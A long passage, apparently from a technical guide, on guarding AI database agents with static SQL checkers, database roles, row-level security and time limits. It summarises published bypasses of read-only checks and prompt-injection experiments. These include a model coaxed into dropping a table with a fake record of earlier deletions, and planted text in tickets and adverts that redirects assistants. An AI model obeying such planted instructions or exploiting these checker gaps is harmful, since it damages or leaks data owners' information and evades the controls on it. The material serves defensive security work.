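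A SQL checker can turn the parsed tree back into text and send that text to the database, which removes anything the parser overlooked. But SQLGlot tries to preserve comments, and MySQL runs the code inside some of them, so the checker has to deliberately leave comments out on MySQL. AWS fixed a flaw in which inline comments got a statement past its MySQL server's read-only check.

As with adding row filters, a bug in the code that prints the query from the tree can change the answer. For PostgreSQL and SQL Server, the database's own parser avoids most mismatches without changing the query. Printing from the tree is better when no such parser is available, as long as the team tests it on past queries and compares the results.

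### A correct tree with a missing check

A perfect parser doesn't help if the checker skips part of the tree. Postgres MCP Pro parses queries with pglast, which uses PostgreSQL's own grammar. The anonymous review *MCP database servers' "read-only mode" is a string check* described Postgres MCP Pro as the only server examined that worked from a parse tree, and recommended it as a reference for the correct design. The flaw in the server's restricted mode became public months later.

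PostgreSQL functions can return rows, so a query can use one in its FROM clause where a table would normally go. This query lists the numbers from 1 to 12, which is useful for a report that must show every month:

```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1, 12)
```

In a simplified tree, the function appears under a node of its own type:

```
Select
├─ columns: *
└─ from
   └─ RangeFunction
      ├─ function: generate_series
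      └─ arguments: 1, 12
```

*Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function*, the advisory from VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number, says that the MCP server checked function names against its allowlist in the list of columns but not in the FROM clause, where the parser represents function calls as RangeFunction nodes. PostgreSQL ran functions in both places, so a file function in the FROM clause could return the contents of a file on the database server.

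George Chen, whom VulnCheck credits with discovering the flaw, reported it on 6 June, according to *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (Callahan, 2026). The article says a fix was still waiting for review when the flaw became public in early September. The site that published the article seems to use AI authors, so its details deserve some caution.

The review was right that checking a query's parse tree is better than checking its first word. But this server's programmers had allowed a type of node without deciding what to check inside it. A useful test is to write a harmless query for each place where the grammar allows a function, replace the function with an unlisted one, and confirm that the checker refuses every version. These places include the column list, FROM, WHERE, ORDER BY, and the arguments of other functions.

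Tencent's WeKnora had a similar gap despite having more checks. According to the security company Kodem, its AI database query tool passed each query through seven:

1. A search for invalid characters and excessive length
2. PostgreSQL's parser
3. A limit of one statement
4. A rule that the statement must be a SELECT
5. A detailed inspection of the tree
6. An allowlist of tables
7. A keyword scan

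The fifth check did not look inside array and row expressions, two types of node that group several values together. An attacker could place a dangerous function inside one, and the other six checks did not stop it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-30860* (2026) says that this could let an attacker run programs on the database server. Version 0.2.12 fixed the flaw in March.

WeKnora's many checks gave little extra protection because most of them didn't test functions. A keyword scan could have been a backup, since a function's name normally appears in the query text wherever the function sits in the parse tree. WeKnora's scan didn't help, probably because its keyword list didn't include the functions that the attack used.

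### The combined procedure

A checker for a read-only agent can combine the two methods in nine steps:

1. Split the text into tokens, using the rules of the database's dialect. Refuse it if a string, quoted name or comment never ends.
2. Make a copy and strip its strings and comments.
3. Scan the copy for forbidden keywords and function names, and record every match and its position.
4. Parse the original text in the same dialect. Refuse it if the parser reports an error.
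5. Count the statements, and refuse unless there is exactly one.
6. Visit every node and refuse any type that isn't on the allowlist.
7. Normalise each function name and trace each table and column to its source. Refuse anything that isn't on the lists.
8. Compare the scan's matches with the tree, and decide.
9. Send the original text to the database, or return a reason to the agent.

Step 8 needs more explanation. The scan can't tell whether `update` is a command or a heading, but the tree can, so a match need not mean a refusal. In pseudocode:

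```
for each match from the scan:
    find the node at the same position in the tree

    if there is no such node:                refuse and log
    if the node is a permitted column
       or an alias:                          ignore the match
    otherwise:                               refuse
```

This query contains two words that would set off a raw scan:

```
SELECT note AS update FROM orders WHERE note = 'DROP off at desk'
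```

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokenise | 10 tokens, with no errors |
| Strip | `SELECT note AS update FROM orders WHERE note = ''` |
| Scan | One match, `update` |
| Parse and count | One statement |
| Classify | A Select with no forbidden nodes |
| Check names and sources | Reads only `orders.note`, which is permitted; calls no functions |
| Compare | The match is an alias, so the checker ignores it |
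| Decide | Allow |

The checker needs to know each word's position because the same word can appear in a query both as a heading and as a command. If a parser doesn't record positions, the checker can refuse every match, though this causes a few more false alarms.

Two checks can miss the same error if they rely on the same faulty component. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an analytics agent with one set of checks before a query runs and another on the results. Both sets use the same descriptions of the data, and the paper warns that one wrong description can let an error through both. A SQL checker should therefore strip text with its own left-to-right pass or a different library from the parser's, so that a bug in one tokenizer doesn't affect both the text scan and the parser.

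### What to do when the passes disagree

Disagreements between the scan and the parser have different causes, and the checker can handle most of them automatically:

| Scan of the copy | Parser and name checks | Likely cause | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Allow, and the word is a column or alias | A harmless name | Allow |
| Match | Allow, but the word is missing from the tree | Parser mismatch | Refuse, and alert the team |
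| Match | Allow, but the word is a function | A gap in the tree search, or conflicting lists | Refuse, and alert the team |
| No match | Refuse | A harmful read, or a function that the scan doesn't list | Refuse |
| Any result | Parse error | Invalid SQL, or a feature missing from the grammar | Refuse, and return the error |

The cases in the second and third rows should almost never occur in ordinary use, so each one probably comes from a bug in the checker or an attempt to get past it. Somebody should read the query and fix the cause before adding an exception.

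A checker shouldn't rely on the text scan alone when parsing fails, because an attacker could avoid the parser's stronger check by writing SQL that the database supports but the parser doesn't.

The model needs a specific error message to rewrite a refused query. SQLGlot's errors describe the problem, such as a missing bracket, and give the line, column and surrounding text. *GROUND* (2026) describes an agent for company data that returns the complete list of failed checks to the model. The model may then revise the query up to three times or decline to answer.

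The agent should correct a syntax error and try again, but some refusals shouldn't lead to another attempt. If the query reads `staff`, the checker should say that the table is off limits, so that the agent can tell the user instead of looking for another route. A detailed message also helps an attacker who is steering the agent, because each refusal reveals part of the rules. This is a bigger problem for a denylist, because the attacker is looking for its gaps, than for an allowlist, because the agent's prompt already describes the permitted tables. The limit on attempts reduces this risk, and the full details can go in a log that the agent can't read.

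The program should also make sure that nothing changes the query after the check. An agent framework might add a row limit or correct a column name before the query reaches the database. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a road crash analysis system that repeats its read-only check immediately before running the query. Repeating the full procedure is safer than repeating only the type check, because a late change can also introduce a function or a table.

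### Does a good parser make the scan redundant?

There are good reasons to drop the scan. In the comparison table, it catches nothing that the full check misses, and it adds a false alarm. It also requires maintaining a second list, and a long list of patterns can make a weak check look thorough, as it did in Langroid.

Checks on the parse tree need not reject many correct queries. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, the checks before execution include an allowlist for the tree and tests of table and column names. Together with the tests on the results, they rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. Because the sample is small, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be around 2%, and a more varied set of questions might produce more of them.

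Running both the text scan and the parser takes far less time than the model takes to write the SQL, so speed isn't a reason to choose only one. In SQLGlot's published benchmarks, its ordinary Python version parses a short query in about 0.25 milliseconds and a query from a standard business benchmark in under 3 milliseconds. A text scan adds very little to that.

Postgres MCP Pro is an example of why the text scan is worth keeping. A scan for `pg_read_file` would have blocked the call in its ordinary spelling, because a scan doesn't depend on which node types the programmer remembered to inspect. An attacker could still have disguised the name, for example with PostgreSQL's Unicode escapes, but would then have had to get past the scan as well as find the gap in the tree search. Using both checks isn't always enough, since WeKnora had both and still failed.

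A second parser could do the text scan's job more thoroughly. The checker would extract the tables and functions with both parsers and reject the query if the lists differed. This could catch disguised names as well as skipped nodes. But every query would have to parse in both, so a team would first have to measure how many of its own queries the second parser couldn't parse.

A team that can build only one check should build the parser check with name allowlists, because a text scan can't determine which tables a query uses. If the team can build both, it should keep the scan small. Scanning for commands such as DROP adds almost nothing when the parser already has a working allowlist of statement types. Scanning for the names of functions that reach files, programs or other servers is more useful, because the serious parser failures of 2026 involved functions inside ordinary SELECTs. The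 scan should look for each name without requiring a bracket after it, and leave the parser to distinguish a function from a column with the same name.

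## How well do static checks work, and what must the database enforce?

Researchers have tested attacks on database agents far more often than they have tested the checks meant to stop them. The most detailed experiment on defences used models from 2023. Later evidence comes mostly from audits, which found gaps in many checks but did not measure how many harmful queries a good check would catch.

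### Seven attacks and four defences

The earlier example of a plain request that produces dangerous SQL, a request to dump the `users` table, comes from *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) built a job-advert website with a chatbot that used LangChain and GPT-3.5. The chatbot's PostgreSQL account could do anything to any table, so the model was the only safeguard.

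The experiments covered two kinds of chatbot: a "chain", which runs one query per question, and an "agent", which can run several. Each attack was run 30 times, and then four defences were tested.

| Attack | Success on the chain | Success on the agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks to drop a table | 100% | 100% | Limited role |
| User asks to change a record | 100% | 100% | Limited role |
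| User asks for a whole table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| User gets a write past a prompt that forbids writes | 100% | 100% | Limited role |
| User reads another person's data despite a prompt that forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Text in a job advert changes the answer another user gets | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Text in a job advert makes the chatbot change someone's email address | Not possible | 100% | Limited role, guard model |

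In the first three attacks, the prompt did not prohibit the request. The fourth is more informative because the prompt allowed only SELECT. The model refused a blunt instruction to ignore the rules and drop the table, but complied when the attacker added an invented record of an earlier, successful deletion.

The team repeated the attacks on six other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Nearly all the attacks worked on every model that could run the chatbot reliably. The main exception was the email attack. It failed on GPT-4, and PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then mentioned the attack in their answer or kept repeating the update. These models are long out of date, so the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues are a better guide to current ones.

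To test the defences, Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an online bookshop with 212,404 books and about two million reviews. The limited database role could only read data. Query rewriting replaced each sensitive table with a filtered subquery. Preloading put the user's own data in the prompt before the conversation began, so the model didn't have to query for it. The guard was a second model that checked the rows returned by each query for planted instructions before the main model saw them.

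The role added almost no time, preloading added 0.7 milliseconds, and rewriting added 1.87 milliseconds. The guard took about 0.4 seconds per check, which made answers 8% to 20% slower. Pedro and colleagues consider the guard only a partial defence because planted text can fool a second model too.

None of the four defences is a static check that refuses queries. Rewriting comes closest because it also parses the SQL, and its running time suggests that a check would be fast. The tests provide less evidence about security. The team ran the defences against the seven attacks they had designed them for, didn't report attempts to get round them, and didn't count how often the guard raised a false alarm.

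No check on SQL would stop the attack that changes another user's answer. The victim asks for job descriptions, and the model writes a correct SELECT that reads only permitted data. The planted text changes the answer after the query has finished.

### Errors in a static gate

The checks in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* rejected none of 140 correct queries, but they let some wrong answers through. In one set of questions, 14 of the 86 answers that passed every check were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a second set.

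These were wrong business figures rather than attacks, on synthetic data, so they don't give a miss rate for harmful queries. They do show that passing the checks is weak evidence that a query does what the user wanted, because a query can use only permitted tables, columns and functions and still add up the wrong rows.

### Audits of real servers

Akamai, an internet security company, used an AI-assisted automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers, including some that aren't for databases. It reports flaws in three, two of which involved a weak check on SQL.

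A static check should read the exact string that the driver will send. The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, checked the agent's query but not a second argument, the database name, which it then added to the front of the SQL. An attacker could therefore inject SQL through the name, and the check made this easier by examining only the first part of the query. Apache released a patch about a month after Akamai reported the flaw.

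The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, accepted any query that began with SELECT. When exposed over a network, it also let anyone who could reach it run queries without logging in. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. StarTree, which develops the server, added an optional login two weeks after Akamai's report, but Akamai says the SQL flaw is still in the code.

The third flaw was in Alibaba's server for its managed databases and didn't involve SQL from an agent. The server's search tool returned table descriptions to anyone who could connect. Alibaba decided not to change the tool.

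Akamai presents the three servers as samples of a wider problem and doesn't say how many of the 300 run SQL, so we can't conclude that 99% are safe.

A second audit found more. According to Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand published ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers in July 2026, including MariaDB's official one. Vivek sorts the causes into three groups:

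- Denylists that left out SET, which can change a database user's password
- Checks that allowed a second statement, or a write after a WITH clause
- Servers that pasted the arguments of a tool call straight into the SQL

At least one combination of flaws let Hildebrand run programs on a PostgreSQL server. Vivek doesn't say how many servers Hildebrand tested, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 14. Vivek's account calls for some caution, because Vivek sells a competing product and misdates Datadog's 2025 study of Anthropic's server to April 2026. But the causes are believable, because ProxySQL's and AWS's servers had the same kinds of flaws.

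When an MCP server gives access to a database without requiring any login, only its static check and the database's permissions protect the data from strangers. In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach and found 68 flaws worth reporting, including SQL injection (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Of these servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to control logins, though some may have used another kind of login and many had nothing to do with databases.

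### Why most alerts may be false

A check with impressive error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if dangerous queries are rare. Suppose the shop's agent sends 10,000 queries, of which 10 are dangerous. The check catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the others. These numbers are only an illustration:

```
real alerts    =     10 × 0.99  =   9.9
false alarms   =  9,990 × 0.01  =  99.9
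share real     =  9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9)  =  9%
```

Only about one alert in eleven flags a dangerous query, so a reviewer may start to approve queries without reading them.

Improving the catch rate barely helps, because it is already close to 100%. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| Harmless queries refused | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |
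| 0.01% | 1 | 91% |

A small test isn't enough to distinguish these rows. Zero rejections in 140 correct queries is consistent with a true rejection rate of 2%, and at that rate only one alert in 21 would be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 correct queries with no rejections. Most teams with a working agent can collect that many from their logs.

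How disruptive a false alarm is depends on who handles it. If the agent rewrites the query and retries, 100 false alarms cause a delay of a few seconds each. If every refusal alerts an engineer, they are far more disruptive. The shop could let the agent handle ordinary refusals and alert a person only to rare signs of attack, such as a second statement or a call to a file function. Vivek also recommends alerts for stacked statements and denylist matches.

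The 99% catch rate is less meaningful against an attacker, because an attacker who finds one gap can use it every time. Early versions of Langroid were open to this kind of attack. The rate is based on the assumption that each dangerous query is a separate draw from the same population, which is reasonable for a model's mistakes.

### What no static check can see

A check reads the query, but not the user's intention, the data or the programs stored in the database.

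Suppose an analyst asks the agent to cancel order 1041, and the model swaps two digits:

```
UPDATE orders SET amount = 0 WHERE order_id = 1014
```

A query that targets the wrong order passes even the strict rule about comparing the table's key with a fixed value, because nothing in its text shows the mistake. A person who sees both the request and the query might notice. A program that compares the numbers in them might too, but it would fail on requests like "cancel Susan's last order", which contain no order number.

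A trigger is a program that the database runs when rows change. The shop might have one that deletes a customer's record when their last order is deleted. The agent's DELETE then names only `orders`, so the tree contains only `orders`, but the database also removes rows from `customers`.

Functions can hide the same kind of effect. A team may put its own function `order_total` on the allowlist because it only adds up amounts. If a programmer later changes the function to record each call in a table, a SELECT that uses it will write to the database. The check will still allow the query because its text hasn't changed.

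Some agents can also bypass the check without using SQL. In the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, the command went through a hosting provider's API, the interface that programs use to manage hosted services, so there was no query to inspect and database permissions didn't apply. Protection has to come from the hosting account, for example through a key that can't delete anything, and from backups that the key can't reach.

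The risk is similar for an agent that also runs Python, because its code can open files or connect to a database directly. Wang and colleagues found that planting harmful code was the most effective way to hijack the open-source agents they tested. DB-GPT ran such code in a Docker container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and none of 150 hijacking attempts got beyond it. On the other three agents, between 2.7% and 9.3% did. The container limited harmful code without having to recognise it, and database permissions limit harmful queries in much the same way.

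### The database's own controls

The database enforces its rules while it runs a query, after it has resolved every name, comment and quotation mark. It therefore can't misread the query in the way that a separate checker can. Each control stops only some kinds of harm:

| Harm | Limited role | Read-only by default | Row-level security | Replica | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting orders or dropping a table | Stops it | Stops mistakes | No help with DROP | Stops it | No help |
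| Reading password hashes | Stops it | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Reading another customer's orders | No help | No help | Stops it | No help | No help |
| Running a program on the server | Stops it | No help | No help | Moves it to another machine | No help |
| Keeping the server busy for hours | No help | No help | No help | Protects the main server | Stops it |

#### A limited role

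In PostgreSQL, an administrator can create a role for the shop's agent with four statements:

```
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, customers TO agent;
```

The agent's role can read only two tables, so PostgreSQL returns an error if a query reads `staff`, whether in a join, a UNION or a subquery. PostgreSQL also supports permissions on single columns, although Pedro and colleagues criticize permissions for working only on whole tables. `GRANT SELECT (staff_id, name) ON staff TO agent` would let the agent read employees' IDs and names but not their password hashes.

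AWS recommends the same three permissions (CONNECT, USAGE and SELECT) for a read-only agent. For an agent that writes, it recommends only the INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE permissions the agent needs. It warns against connecting as an administrator, because an administrator can read stored credentials and end other users' sessions. In its bulletin on the MySQL server whose check failed on inline comments, AWS calls the MySQL user's permissions "the effective boundary".

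Vivek's claim that a role with only SELECT permission can't change the database, whatever SQL it receives, is nearly right. In PostgreSQL, however, every role can call a newly created function unless an administrator revokes that permission. A function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's permissions, so a read-only role could change data through one. Before version 15, any role could also create tables in the default schema unless an administrator had revoked that permission, so SELECT INTO could have succeeded. Administrators should therefore review permissions on functions and schemas as well as tables.

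#### Read-only transactions

Another setting makes every transaction read-only unless the session asks for something else:

```
ALTER ROLE agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The read-only rule adds protection beyond the role's permissions because PostgreSQL also applies it to changes made by functions. If `order_total` tries to write to a table, the query fails, even if the function runs as its owner.

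A session can switch the setting off, so it protects against a model's mistakes but gives little protection against an attacker unless something else prevents the agent from changing settings.

#### Row-level security

Row-level security attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies it to each query. For the agent that answers customers' questions about their orders, the condition could be:

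```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer_id')::int);
```

Before running a query for customer 17, the program sets `shop.customer_id` to 17, using the number from the customer's login. The earlier UNION query for everybody's orders would then return only customer 17's, because PostgreSQL filters both branches.

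Vivek warns that a common error in this last step is using SET, which leaves the customer's number in place until the session ends. If a connection pool then gives the session to someone else, their queries may run as customer 17. SET LOCAL avoids this because the value disappears at the end of the transaction.

The policy also doesn't restrict a role that is exempt from it, such as a superuser. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from the security firm General Analysis. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, and one ticket contains planted instructions. The assistant connects to Supabase, a hosted PostgreSQL service, under a role that bypasses all row-level security, so the policies can't prevent a leak.

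PostgreSQL's row-level security has had bugs too. Atlas' *Query Validation and Safety Gates for Text-to-SQL Pipelines* lists two: CVE-2024-10976, which involved subqueries, and CVE-2025-8713, which leaked hidden rows through the statistics the database uses to plan queries. Teams that rely on row-level security need to install updates promptly.

#### A replica

A replica is a second database server that continuously copies changes from the main one. The usual kind of PostgreSQL replica accepts only reads, and a session can't change that with SET. A superuser can promote the replica to an independent server that accepts writes, but an ordinary role can't unless an administrator has granted it permission. For an agent with a limited role, a replica therefore blocks writes much more reliably than the default setting on the role. It also keeps slow queries off the server that takes customers'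 orders.

A replica contains the same secrets as the main database, so the agent still needs a role that cannot read `staff`. A replica also cannot replace a backup, because it copies deletions too. Its data can be a few seconds old, which rarely matters for a sales report but could confuse a customer who has just placed an order.

#### Time limits

A harmless-looking SELECT can occupy a server for hours. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the open-source agent LAMBDA joined two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a join condition, which produces about 190 trillion row pairs. The program had no way to cancel a query, and the agent stopped responding for 30 minutes.

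In PostgreSQL, an administrator can limit this by setting `statement_timeout` on the agent's role. Vivek also recommends `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout`, which closes sessions that leave a transaction open, and a LIMIT on every query. A LIMIT caps the number of rows returned but doesn't always reduce the database's work, because a query that sorts or adds up a whole table must read it all first.

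The program can also run EXPLAIN on the query and refuse it if the database estimates that it will take too much work, as Atlas suggests. It must count the statements first, because EXPLAIN covers only the first statement in a stacked query and the database would run the second. The estimates can be badly wrong when a few values are very common, so a time limit is still necessary.

### Exposing tables instead of SQL

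A team can also move the permissions into the MCP server, as Microsoft (2026) does in its SQL MCP Server, part of Data API builder. A configuration file lists the tables, views and stored procedures that the server exposes, which Microsoft calls entities. For each entity, the team chooses which roles may use it, what they may do with it and which fields they may see. The team can also expose tables and columns under different names from those in the database.

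This allowlist is easier to manage than a set of queries written in advance, because a team usually knows which tables an agent needs before it knows what questions the agent will have to answer.

The configuration can still be too permissive. Microsoft's example adds the customers table with the permission `anonymous:*`, which allows every operation without a login. This is convenient for a first try with test data but would be dangerous in production. Data API builder's roles are also separate from the database's own, so the account that the server uses to connect should have narrow permissions too.

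### Is the static check still worth having?

People who recommend several layers disagree about which to rely on most. Atlas calls the application's checks the primary controls and the database's permissions a backstop. AWS and Vivek want the database role to set the limit on what queries can do, and the check to catch problems earlier.

The published failures support AWS and Vivek's position. A role with only SELECT permission on the right tables would have blocked both Sawicki's renaming of a table through ProxySQL and the deletions in Datadog's demonstration, even if nobody had foreseen those tricks. Reliable checks are also hard to write. Atlas recommends five layers of protection, but its minimal example parses only the first statement and looks for forbidden operations only at the root of the syntax tree, so it would allow a DROP in a second statement.

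But the check can protect the settings that other controls depend on, which a role can't do. Any role can change `statement_timeout`, turn off its read-only default or set `shop.customer_id` to 18. A statement allowlist blocks `SET`, and a function allowlist blocks `set_config`. Together, these make it much harder for an agent to remove the time limit, the read-only default and the row filter.

The check can also enforce rules about how a query uses data. PostgreSQL can't let a role average salaries without also letting it list them, except through a view or function written for the purpose. It also has no permission that allows DELETE only with a WHERE clause. Requiring that clause is probably the check's most useful rule for an agent that has to write data, because the role must allow the DELETE and the static check is the last thing that can stop it.

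A static check also runs before the query reaches the database, which saves the database some work and prevents a harmful statement from starting. The check can give the agent a reason for the refusal, but this helps less when the database gives a clear error message too. If the agent queries `staff`, PostgreSQL returns "permission denied for table staff", which is clear enough for any model. The check's message is more useful where the database would give none. Row-level security, for example, removes rows without an error, so it can produce the same misleading totals as query rewriting. A check can return a message saying that the agent may not calculate totals for the whole shop.

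Atlas points out that a model told why its query was refused may remove whatever caused the error, including a filter that protected other people's data. Atlas recommends sending policy refusals to the application instead of the model. That seems too strict when the agent has picked a forbidden table by mistake, but the program should check every rewritten query as thoroughly as the first.

A team that has neither should set up the role first, since it takes four statements and an afternoon of testing. A team that already has both can find out how much it relies on the static check by turning the check off on a test copy of the database and sending the seven harmful queries from the earlier comparison of scans and parsers, adapted to its own tables and dialect. The static check is the only protection against any queries that still succeed.
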